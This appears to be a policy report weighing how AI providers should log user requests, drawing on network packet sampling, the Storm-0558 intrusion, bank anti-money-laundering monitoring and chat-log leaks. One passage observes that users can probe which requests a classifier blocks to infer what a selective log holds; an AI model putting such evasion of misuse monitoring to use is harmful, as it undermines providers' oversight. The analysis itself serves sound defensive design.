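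Keeping alerts is selective logging. Full capture and summaries are both blanket logging, but summaries contain much less detail, so a team can keep them far longer. Wagner (2006) describes a collection from the Swiss academic network that received about 60 million summaries an hour and had kept all of them since March 2003. The Berkeley laboratory didn't have enough disk space to hold even a few days of its full traffic.

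### What random sampling loses

Routers often inspect only one packet in every N because inspecting them all would take too much computing power. If the router picks packets at random with probability q, the chance that it records at least one packet from an event of n packets is:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

When one packet in 1,000 is logged at random, a scan of 100 packets has a 9.5% chance of leaving any trace, while a download of 10,000 packets is almost certain to leave one. Random sampling is therefore more likely to catch large connections, but an intruder looking for a way in usually makes many tiny ones.

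In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006) tested how sampling affects detection. They ran a detector that looks for sudden jumps in the number of new connections on 17 hours of traffic from a large internet provider's backbone. It found 21 jumps in the complete data. They then thinned the data in four ways, adjusting the methods so that each kept about the same number of connections, and ran the detector again.

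| Sampling method | Jumps found with 37% of connections kept | With 8% kept | With 1.5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Random whole connections | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Whole connections, favoring large ones | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Random start, then the rest of the connection | 18 | 2 | 1 |

For random packets, the three columns correspond to keeping one packet in 10, 100 and 1,000. The methods in the last two rows do badly because most of the jumps came from small connections, and engineers designed these methods to measure heavy users of the network accurately. A sample that is excellent for usage statistics can therefore be nearly useless for security.

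The researchers did not check whether the 21 jumps were attacks, so their experiment measures how closely detection on sampled data matches detection on full data rather than how many attacks sampling hides.

They also tested detectors for port scans, in which someone probes many addresses or services for a way in. One detector found 79.6% of known scanners with complete data, but only 45.6% with one packet in 500. With one packet in 10, it found slightly more than with complete data, about 81%, but its false alarms tripled. The detector treats a connection with only an opening packet as a failed attempt, and sampling had reduced many ordinary connections to that one packet.

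The same thing could happen to an AI provider that samples single requests. A security tester may establish in the first message that a client has authorized a test, then ask for an exploit in the tenth. A reviewer who sees only the tenth message could easily mistake the tester for an attacker.

Sampling whole accounts would avoid this, but it isn't better for every kind of misuse. A provider that keeps a random 1% of requests would probably hold at least one of the 200 sent by the password thief in the earlier example. If it instead keeps everything from 1% of accounts, there is a 99% chance that it holds none of them. Against a campaign that uses 3,500 accounts, like Alibaba's copying of Claude, it would hold complete records for about 35 accounts. I therefore expect account sampling to work well against large campaigns and badly against individuals.

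### Finding a worm in one packet per thousand

Sampled data can still reveal a large event if analysts measure the right thing. In a paper in the Software Engineering Institute's *FloCon 2006 Proceedings*, Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues studied a week of Swiss network records that included the outbreak of the Blaster worm in August 2003. Blaster spread by trying to contact huge numbers of addresses.

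The researchers reconstructed approximate packets from unsampled connection summaries, then sampled those packets at rates from one in 10 to one in 1,000. Because they knew what the Blaster worm's packets looked like, they could remove them to get a nearly ideal picture of normal traffic. The difference between the traffic with and without the worm was the size of the anomaly at each sampling rate.

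The Blaster outbreak caused a large rise in the number of connections in the unsampled data, but that rise shrank drastically under sampling and was almost undetectable at the higher sampling rates. The total packet count remained accurate under sampling, but it was little help in detecting the outbreak because Blaster made up less than 1% of packets.

What did work was entropy, a measure of how evenly traffic is spread over different addresses. If a share pᵢ of connections goes to address i, the entropy is:

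H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is low when most connections go to a few popular servers and high when they scatter widely. The Blaster worm scattered connections widely, and a random sample of them was still scattered, so the worm's effect on entropy barely shrank even when only one packet in 1,000 was kept.

This is a good result for sampling, but it comes from one worm on one network. Real defenders also lack perfect knowledge of normal traffic to compare against. The method only works if the attack is large enough to change the overall traffic pattern, and one careful intruder would not change it. Tanja Zseby's talk in the same proceedings argued for wider use of sampling, but listed stealth attacks and slow port scans among the events that sampling handles poorly.

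A provider that kept one AI request in 1,000 would have about 3,000 requests from a day when Alibaba sent 3 million. A fixed prompt repeated across them would be easy to spot. But the provider would have only an 18% chance of keeping any of the password thief's requests.

### The Time Machine

Some methods of selective recording work better than random selection. *Anomaly Sampling* (Moore, 2006) proposed favoring packets containing something new, such as a computer using a service for the first time. Existing systems at the time concentrated on accurately counting the largest streams of traffic.

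The Time Machine, a recorder developed by researchers in Munich and Berkeley, uses a simpler rule. It keeps only the first part of every connection, say 20 KB, and deletes the oldest data when its disk is full.

Keeping only the first 20 KB of each connection works because a few connections carry most of the data. In *Building a Time Machine*, Kornexl, Paxson and colleagues (2005) found that only 12% of the Berkeley laboratory's connections were larger than 20 KB, but these carried 96% of the bytes. The start of a connection is also often the most useful part for an investigator, since it tends to contain logins and file names. In a simulation, storing four days of traffic with the 20 KB limit took at most 68 GB. Without the limit, 64 GB would hold only three hours of traffic.

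Before that, the laboratory had saved space with a hand-written filter of 85 terms that skipped some kinds of traffic, including all web traffic, and kept about 4% of the data. The filter missed the traffic from a break-in that the Time Machine then helped staff diagnose. Maier and colleagues report that a later version of the Time Machine kept 0.6 TB of 22.7 TB over two weeks, or 2.6%. This was a smaller share than the filter had kept, but it included something from every connection, even in the categories the filter had skipped.

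At three sites, between 91% and 94% of connections fit within a 10 KB limit. These figures slightly overstate how well the limit works, because more than half of all connections carried no content. Among those that did, the limit cut off 14% to 19%.

The new version also worked with the laboratory's intrusion detector. When the detector raised an alert other than a scan warning, the Time Machine stopped truncating that connection, kept more of the suspect's later traffic and permanently saved the suspect's traffic from the previous hour. During the two weeks, the detector lifted the truncation limit for 427 individual connections. A recorder that starts only when an alert arrives could not have saved the traffic from before the alert.

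The stored content helped staff find out whether attacks had worked. Many attackers try to trick web servers into returning a file of passwords. A server may reply "OK" but send only a harmless error page, so staff had to read the reply to know whether it contained the passwords. Similarly, an AI provider that keeps a suspicious prompt without the model's answer can't tell whether the attempt worked.

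The Time Machine also had weaknesses. An attacker who waits until after the limit leaves no record of the harmful part. In one real case, staff recovered only the first 15 KB of a malicious program's code from storage. The researchers considered making the limit random so that attackers couldn't plan around it. During a flood at the Munich site, active connections jumped from about 500,000 to 3 or 4 million within 30 seconds, and the recorder dropped many packets and eventually ran out of memory.

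This rule would work poorly if applied directly to AI conversations, because a user can begin with harmless small talk and an agent may work for hours before doing anything suspicious. The more useful idea is to keep some data from everyone for a short time, then much more after a warning.

### Deciding after the whole trace is in

Engineers who run large websites use a similar idea to find faults. One click may pass through dozens of programs, and a trace records its whole path. With head sampling, the software decides at the start whether to keep the trace, usually at random. With tail sampling, it waits until the trace is complete and keeps it if, for example, something failed or took too long.

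Suppose a site handles a million clicks and 100 of them fail. Head sampling at 1% keeps 10,000 traces, and on average only one of them is a failure. Tail sampling can keep all 100 failures. If it also keeps a random 1% of the successful clicks for comparison, it stores about 10,100 traces, only 1% more than head sampling.

This saves long-term storage, but the site still has to create every trace, send it to a central collector and hold it until it decides whether to keep it. A research system called Hindsight, presented in 2023, reduces that work by leaving trace data in temporary memory on each machine and collecting it only when a symptom such as an error appears. Either way, engineers have to describe the symptom in advance, so a strange trace that is neither slow nor broken will probably be lost.

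OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source tracing tools, waits 30 seconds by default before deciding which records to keep, which is long enough for a click. An AI provider that wanted to judge a user's full activity would have to wait days or weeks, and it would be running a blanket log during that time.

### The mail log that exposed Storm-0558

In 2023, hackers linked to China, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, stole email from 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove someone has logged in. A flaw in Microsoft's systems made the forged tokens work for business and government mail, so the hackers looked like legitimate users.

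The State Department noticed the intrusions on June 15, about a month after they began. It had written its own detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time someone opens a message. The rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft the next day.

At the time, that log came only with Microsoft's premium auditing product, which the State Department had paid for but many other customers had not. In July 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said they knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity.

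The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government to investigate major cyber incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that cloud companies give customers free logs of all access to the customers' data and keep those logs for at least six months by default.

Microsoft had already begun to change its policy. In July 2023 it announced that customers with standard auditing would get detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log data that had previously required the premium product. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

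The State Department case is good evidence for recording events that nobody has flagged. The forged tokens passed the login checks, so a log of only suspicious logins could easily have missed them. The case is weaker evidence for storing content, because the department found the hackers through MailItemsAccessed, which records who opened what and with which software, but not the text of the messages.

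A log kept for a shorter time caused a separate problem. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that they had taken it from a file created by a system crash in April 2021, but said that it had no logs that could show the theft because of its retention policies. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had not found a crash file containing the key.

### How long do intruders stay hidden?

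The US government set much longer retention periods after an earlier espionage campaign that spread through software from SolarWinds. In August 2021 a White House memorandum, M-21-31, required federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in storage they could search quickly and for another 18 months in cheaper storage. They had to keep full packet captures for only 72 hours. The required retention period was therefore about 300 times as long for records of events as for raw content.

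Agencies were supposed to reach the memorandum's most advanced logging level by August 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 3 of 23 agencies had done so and 17 were still at the lowest level, officially "not effective". An order to keep everything wasn't enough to produce usable logs, and agencies cited staff shortages and technical difficulties as obstacles.

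The security company Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. In the cases it investigated in 2024, the median time from break-in to discovery was 11 days, down from 416 days in 2011. Much of that fall reflects ransomware, because attackers who demand a ransom reveal the break-in themselves. The median in 2024 was 5 days when the attackers revealed the intrusion, 10 days when the victim found it, and 26 days when another outside party reported it.

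A 30-day log would therefore cover all of a typical intrusion in Mandiant's cases. But these figures are medians, so half the intrusions lasted longer, and they exclude undiscovered intrusions. Investigators also need time to work out which records matter. In the Storm-0558 case, a 30-day log would already have begun to lose records of the earliest activity by the time the State Department noticed the intrusion.

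These figures may not carry over to AI providers. Mandiant measures how long an intruder is in a victim's network before someone discovers it. A provider needs to know how long it takes for evidence of a crime to lead back to a particular model, which could be much longer. A thief might get a script in January and use it in March, and the victim might not find a copy until April. But a provider can also look for misuse in its own traffic without waiting for a victim.

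### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The biggest difference from AI monitoring is that harmful network activity often follows a recognizable pattern. A scan touches hundreds of addresses, and stolen data leaves in unusual volumes, so security teams can learn a lot without reading any content. But harmful and harmless AI requests can have identical metadata. A record that an account sent 2,000 words at noon and received 800 back does little to distinguish a phishing email from a wedding speech.

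This makes the content of AI requests more useful to investigators than most packet content, especially since much network traffic is now encrypted. It also makes the content more sensitive. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles in full sentences, which reveal much more than a summary of their network connections. The success of connection summaries is therefore a reason for AI providers to keep account and timing data for longer than text, but it doesn't show that such data could replace the text.

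Attackers in the two fields also differ in what they can learn about the logging. An outsider can't tell which packets a router will sample at random, so the only sure way to avoid being sampled is to send fewer. Storm-0558 had no obvious way to test its methods against a rule the State Department had written for itself. An AI user can see which requests the classifier blocks and, if the provider stores only what that classifier flags, can infer a good deal about what the log contains. An advantage of random sampling is that the user would learn much less about what was logged.

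Storage space was the main constraint on the Berkeley laboratory's logging, but it may not be for AI text. If the hypothetical provider's 100 million daily requests averaged 10 KB each, they would total 1 TB a day, less than the laboratory's daily traffic in 2005. Long agent sessions could make the total many times larger, but a company that can afford to run the model could still afford to store the logs.

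In both fields, analysts' attention is more limited than disk space. The Berkeley laboratory had 66,000 alerts in two weeks, and 98% of them concerned scans, which left about 1,300 others, or more than 90 a day. With the first version of the Time Machine, analysts had to retrieve the traffic for each alert by hand, so they concentrated on a few that looked important and risked overlooking serious ones. Maier and colleagues made the stored traffic more useful by having software attach it to each alert automatically.

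A team can also record and detect the right thing but fail to act on it in time. When thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, its security software raised alarms about the malicious programs, but staff did not respond soon enough. Storing more data makes this problem worse if it only adds alerts, as follows from Axelsson's base-rate argument. Storing more data helps if most of it stays unread until an investigator has a specific question, such as which account asked for a particular script.

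## What does bank transaction monitoring show?

US banks keep a record of nearly every transaction for five years, scan many of those transactions with software, and report a small share of them to the government. The system grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and file reports.

### From a deposit to a report

When a customer deposits $9,500 in cash, the bank records the deposit, and its monitoring software later compares it with the account's other activity and with a set of rules called scenarios. Like an AI provider's log, this check usually comes too late to stop the activity it covers. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) quotes a New York rule that requires banks to monitor transactions "after their execution".

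FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, breaks the process into five parts:

1. Software, an employee or a police inquiry identifies unusual activity and raises an alert.
2. Analysts review the alerts. They clear most of them and investigate the rest.
3. The bank decides whether the activity calls for a suspicious activity report (SAR).
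4. If so, staff write the report and file it.
5. The bank keeps monitoring the customer and files again if the activity continues.

SARs go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that stores them for investigators to search. FinCEN (2025) explains that a bank must file if at least $5,000 is involved and the bank has reason to suspect, for example, that a customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

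If a bank analyst clears an alert on a customer in March and the police ask about the same person in September, the bank still has the whole account history, because clearing an alert doesn't delete anything. Selective AI logging, by contrast, discards any request that isn't flagged.

### What do banks have to keep?

*Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, requires banks to keep a statement or ledger showing every transaction in every deposit account. For most electronic transfers of $3,000 or more, the sender's bank must keep more detail: the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the identity of the recipient's bank. It must also be able to find the transfer by the sender's name.

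Banks don't have to keep copies of checks for $100 or less, or of payroll, dividend and similar checks from accounts that issue at least 100 checks a month. Transfers between banks, securities brokers and government bodies are exempt from the $3,000 rule. These exceptions mostly reduce the detail in the records, since the transactions still appear on account statements.

eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period* sets the retention period at five years and requires banks to store the records so that they can retrieve them within a reasonable time. The international standard is similar. Recommendation 11 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asks countries to require at least five years of transaction records, detailed enough to reconstruct individual transactions.

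Recent US reforms have mainly targeted monitoring and reporting. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions focus their resources on higher-risk areas. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July. The rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury was also considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

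In November, regulators also withdrew a 2020 proposal to make banks keep more records, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). It would have lowered the threshold from $3,000 to $250 for transfers into or out of the country. Critics warned in some of the nearly 3,000 comments that the change would burden small institutions and push people who send money home toward less regulated services.

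### How many alerts are false?

People who sell or write about monitoring software often say that 90–95% of alerts are false, usually without citing a dataset or defining "false". FinCEN's official annual statistics can't be used to check this figure because they count reports, not alerts.

The best-known data come from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. The 19 institutions in the study had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. The share of false alerts may be lower than the 96% this ratio implies, because one SAR can cover several alerts. If the average SAR covered three, 12% of alerts contributed to a report. The banks weren't a random sample, and the group was arguing for lighter rules.

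A cleared alert means that an analyst, using what the bank knew, saw too little reason to file a report. The customer may still have laundered money, and a filed report doesn't prove that a crime occurred. The 90–95% figure is plausible as the share of alerts that lead to no report, but it doesn't measure the software's precision in detecting money laundering.

Even so, banks work with alerts that Axelsson's lone security officer would have learned to ignore, because they employ people to clear alerts and face penalties if alerts aren't cleared.

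### Who uses the reports?

The official figures for reports are much better. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs from all types of institution and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs). Institutions have to file a CTR when a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, including about 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. Filings have been rising, so the different start dates can't explain the gap. The two totals probably use different counting rules.

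The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) filed from 2014 through 2023. This figure doesn't apply to suspicious activity reports (SARs), though critics of the system sometimes confuse the two kinds of report.

The most useful figures on investigations come from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax service's detectives.

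| Use of bank reports by IRS-CI, fiscal year 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Cases in which investigators searched the reports | 94% |
| New cases whose main subject appeared in at least one report | 88.6% |
| New cases that began with a report | 11.7% |

Investigators thus use the reports far more often as background to a case than as its starting point. They mainly search FinCEN's database as an archive once they have a name. Such an archive can be useful even if many of its reports are not, as long as people can search it.

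### Splitting deposits to stay under $10,000

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) in 1972, and the threshold has always been public. Customers can therefore avoid a CTR by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. For example, a customer with $28,100 could deposit $9,500 on Monday, $9,200 on Tuesday and $9,400 on Wednesday.

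Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The offense depends on the purpose of the transactions, so it can cover any amount, any number of days and more than one bank. The money need not come from a crime. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together cash transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same day. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another, the bank has to file a CTR for $11,000.

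Adding up a single day's deposits doesn't catch a customer who spreads $28,100 in cash over three days. To catch that, a bank needs a pattern rule, which might raise an alert when an account's daily cash deposits are all $10,000 or less but total more than $25,000 in five business days. The rule works only if the bank has kept records of the smaller deposits. If it had stored only transactions above $10,000, it would have no record of this customer's deposits.

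The smaller deposits also help clear innocent people. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 to $9,800 a day would set off the same alert. But if it has banked similar sums for two years, and the amounts rise on holidays, an analyst can see that the deposits are probably ordinary revenue. FinCEN's October 2025 guidance confirms that amounts near $10,000 don't require a SAR unless there is reason to suspect evasion.

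A customer can also use several banks, so that each has records of only part of the pattern. US law allows registered institutions to share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 had registered by fiscal year 2025. FinCEN counted about 65,000 SARs that mentioned such sharing, or 1.4% of the total. Companies that are legally allowed to combine their records evidently may not do it often.

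Regulators can make splitting transactions more work by lowering the reporting threshold in places where they expect trouble. Until March 2027, check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses along parts of the southwest border have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Raising the national threshold would make splitting easier. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of CTRs every year since 2014. According to IRS data, the median amounts on the CTRs used in its investigations were $12,000 to $12,543, so an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed more than half of those reports.

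### Testing below the line

Banks have to choose the thresholds in their own pattern rules, and they can check them with below-the-line testing. Analysts sample activity that fell just short of an alert and review it as if the software had flagged it. *Optimizing your AML program with above-the-line, below-the-line testing*, by the software vendor Abrigo, explains that banks also test higher thresholds to find out how many unproductive alerts they could avoid.

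In an invented example, the $25,000 rule produced 2,000 alerts last quarter, and 160 of them led to SARs. Another 3,000 cases fell between $20,000 and $25,000. Analysts reviewed a random 200 of those and decided that 10 deserved a SAR.

| Five-day cash total | Cases | Cases reviewed | SARs among those reviewed | Estimated SARs in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $25,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 160 |
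| $20,000 to $25,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 150 |

The bank has probably missed about 150 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the lower group, but the sample is small, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 80 to 270. Lowering the threshold to $20,000 would nearly double the number of SARs, but analysts would have to review two and a half times as many alerts. If the analysts had found nothing in the 200 cases, the bank would have had much better grounds for keeping the threshold where it was.

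An AI provider that discards everything below its classifier's threshold can't run this test.

The test covers only cases near the line, so it wouldn't reveal a launderer who deposits $4,000 a week or one who uses a type of payment the software doesn't scan.

The FFIEC tells examiners to check whether a bank's filtering criteria are reasonable and whether someone independent has validated the method. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that regulators have punished institutions that let staff size determine the outcome of the tests.

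In the best-known example, federal prosecutors said in 2018 that U.S. Bank had capped its alerts based on how many its staff could handle. When the bank tested transactions that fell below its alert thresholds, between 30% and 80% of those that analysts reviewed led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank stopped the tests and eventually paid $613 million in penalties.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

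TD Bank's American business had a more basic problem, because its software never scanned most transactions. According to prosecutors in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank deliberately left out all domestic automated clearinghouse payments (the system behind most direct deposits and bill payments), most checks and many other types of transaction. From January 1, 2018, to April 12, 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion.

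The bank also added no new scenarios to the software from 2014 through 2022, even as it introduced new products. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* attributes the neglect to a "flat cost paradigm", under which the bank postponed or canceled anti-laundering projects. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and five employees helped one of the networks.

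Some of the activity the bank missed was conspicuous. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school's blog, Da Ying Sze moved over $400 million through the bank from 2017 to 2021 and later pleaded guilty to money laundering. Most of the money was cash, which he often carried into branches in bags. He wasn't keeping his transactions under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The bank filed more than 500 CTRs on them, for an average of about $800,000 each. But those reports didn't identify him, so a search of the CTRs for his name would not have found them.

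TD Bank settled in October 2024 for total penalties of about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), which describes TD as the first bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. The bank accepted five years of probation and several years of outside monitoring. The total included a record $1.3 billion penalty from FinCEN, which found that the bank had failed to file SARs on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. FinCEN had already fined the bank in 2013 for failing to report activity connected with a Ponzi scheme.

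The $1.5 billion is less than 0.01% of the $18.3 trillion, and some of that $1.5 billion was probably in the part that the bank did monitor. This gives a rough idea of how rare reportable activity can be, though nobody has measured how much more of it there was.

TD Bank failed to scan most of its transactions, but it had a legal duty to keep the records, so at least part of the gap could be fixed by scanning them later. This is the reverse of zero data retention at an AI company, which may scan requests as they arrive but does not keep them.

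### Searching old transactions again

A bank corrects missed reports through a look-back. Often on a regulator's orders, it runs improved rules over transactions from a past period, has analysts review the new alerts, and files the SARs it should have filed at the time. FinCEN required a look-back from TD Bank, along with an independent monitor for four years.

When U.S. Bank reexamined six months of transactions without the old limits, it generated about 24,000 additional alerts and filed more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 11 alerts. The reports came too late to stop the payments, but they could still help investigators find accounts, accomplices and money.

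A look-back can't go further back than the records. If TD Bank had kept only the required five years of records, a look-back that started on the day of the settlement would have reached October 2019. Records from the first 21 months of the gap, or 28% of it, would have been gone. With a 30-day window, no records from the gap would have been left, because monitoring had resumed six months before the settlement. In practice, banks often keep records for longer than required, and a company under investigation has to preserve evidence.

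Banks also search old records when the government gives them a name. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN passed on 1,065 requests from law enforcement agencies about 6,883 people and organizations suspected of terrorism or money laundering. Financial institutions checked their accounts and transactions and returned 64,259 matches, an average of about nine per subject. A bank can run such a search even if it found nothing suspicious beforehand.

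### What do critics say?

The most common complaint is that banks report too much to avoid blame. Suppose filing a SAR costs a bank $200, while failing to file one that regulators later consider necessary costs $1 million on average. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance that regulators will consider the report necessary is above one in 5,000. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) modeled the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* and concluded that excessive fines can make reports less informative, because banks stop distinguishing serious cases from trivial ones.

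Paperwork gave banks another reason to file pointless reports. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* reports that a Treasury official acknowledged the industry's complaint that banks had to document their decisions not to file in more and more detail. The October 2025 guidance states that the law requires no such documentation. That removes one reason to file needlessly, but banks still face a much larger penalty for failing to report a serious case.

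Defenders reply that an unimportant report can become important later. When GAO asked about doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report, law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose intelligence. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) gives FinCEN's estimate that the change would have cut banks' CTRs by 65% and their SARs by 21% in 2018. The possibility that a report will matter later is a good reason to keep the information somewhere, but a weaker reason to send all of it to the government, since banks keep records of the underlying transactions for five years anyway.

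Customers can lose services as well. GAO found that the 11 banks it studied generally limited access to some higher-risk products and services to control compliance costs. A bank is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a SAR, so a customer whose account it closes may never learn why. In September 2026, regulators clarified that banks may tell customers that a closure might relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from. This helps an innocent customer correct a mistake if the bank chooses to do either.

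Privacy advocates object that the government collects financial details about millions of people whom nobody has accused of a crime. In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool, and searches of the data, including those through agencies' own systems, exceeded 63.9 million. Defenders reply that banks keep the complete account histories, and investigators generally need a subpoena or another legal process to get them. This does limit what the government can see, but the selective part of the system is still large, with 26 million SARs and CTRs a year.

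It is also unclear how much crime the system prevents. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't work. The title understates how much investigators use the reports if the 275 are only the investigations that began with one, because investigators also search the reports in many other cases. The FBI, for example, linked SARs or CTRs to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

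But a link doesn't show that the report made a difference. Neither does IRS-CI's 98% conviction rate in cases with a bank report, without the rate for similar cases that had none. GAO found that agencies struggle to measure how much any one report contributed, since it is usually one of many sources. In 2024, GAO was still calling for better information on whether federal efforts were effective (*Anti-Money Laundering*). After more than 50 years, there is good evidence that investigators use these records, but little evidence of how much laundering the records prevent.

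### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Bank transactions are structured data. Each has an amount, a date and usually a payer and a payee, so the rule for flagging split deposits needs only simple arithmetic. Similar arithmetic can't distinguish a security tester's AI requests from a thief's. A classifier's threshold is also harder to test than a dollar limit such as $25,000, because the meaning of a score such as 0.4 can change every time engineers retrain the classifier.

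Banks also verify their customers' names and collect tax numbers, and large banks ask new customers what they expect to use the account for. An AI provider may have only an email address and a payment card. If the customer is a business, the provider may know the company well but not the person typing. This makes it much harder to find one person's earlier activity, even in a complete log, and easier for a banned user to return.

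The law requires every US bank to keep transaction records, so no bank can win customers by promising to delete them. AI customers, however, can often choose a provider or model that stores less data. If one AI company adopts blanket logging on its own, legitimate customers and some of the misusers it hoped to find may move to a competitor.

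## What are the privacy, legal and security costs of keeping everything?

As long as an AI provider stores a conversation, thieves can steal it, employees can snoop on it, courts can demand it and managers can find a new use for it. Most of the people exposed to these risks have done nothing wrong. In the running example, only 300 of the 3 billion requests in a 30-day blanket log are harmful.

### Thieves, insiders and new uses

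The largest exposures of AI chats so far came from databases that companies had left open. In January 2026, Maiberg reported in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* that a security researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, some users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly or asked it to write suicide notes.

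A year earlier, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek within minutes of starting to look. Fortune (2025) reported that anyone on the internet could read it without a password. A Wiz researcher told Communications of the ACM that the database contained over a million lines of log streams, along with chat history and API secrets, and that an outsider could have taken full control of it.

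These were elementary mistakes, and researchers reported them. They are weak evidence of how often a large provider with strict controls would leak its log, but good evidence of what a thief would find in it. Apps like Chat & Ask AI often run on other companies' models, so the app can still hold a copy of a conversation after the model's provider has deleted its own.

A short retention window also limits a theft less than it seems to, because a thief can keep copying new requests after breaking in. If the window is W days and the thief copies new requests for L days, the thief gets W + L days of traffic. With a 30-day window and an 11-day intrusion, the median in Mandiant's cases, that is 41 days, or 4.1 billion requests for the invented provider. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a thief inside the live system could still copy 11 days of requests as they passed through, but not the 30 days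 before the break-in.

In the best-documented insider case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2023 that Ring, a home camera company owned by Amazon, had let every employee and hundreds of contractors watch any customer's videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women. Anthropic's access rules for Fable 5 are much stricter, but the record of each access deters snooping only if somebody checks it.

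The same month, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings for years and using them to improve its software. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. Companies can also change their terms openly. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users to let it train models on their chats. If they agree, it keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The change applied to old conversations only if the user resumed them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), Anthropic promises not to use the data it keeps under the Fable 5 rule for training or anything else unrelated to safety. Customers have to trust Anthropic to keep this promise for as long as it holds their data.

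### The New York Times preservation order

The best-known case of court-ordered access to chat logs was about copyright, not misuse. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news publishers followed. The logs became evidence because they could show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles for real users.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve those logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. A better search tool might have made a narrower order possible.

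In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Law360 reported that District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless required the company to keep preserving the logs. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

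| Customers | Did the order cover them? | What happened to their data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI kept even chats that users had deleted |
| API customers without ZDR | Yes | OpenAI kept requests it would normally have removed after 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Normal deletion continued; the judge clarified on May 27 that Enterprise was excluded |
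| API customers with ZDR | No | OpenAI had no prompts or answers to preserve |

The ZDR customers didn't need an exemption, because OpenAI never logged their prompts and answers and so had none to preserve. Enterprise customers had weaker protection, because OpenAI did store their conversations and their exemption depended on how the judge read the order.

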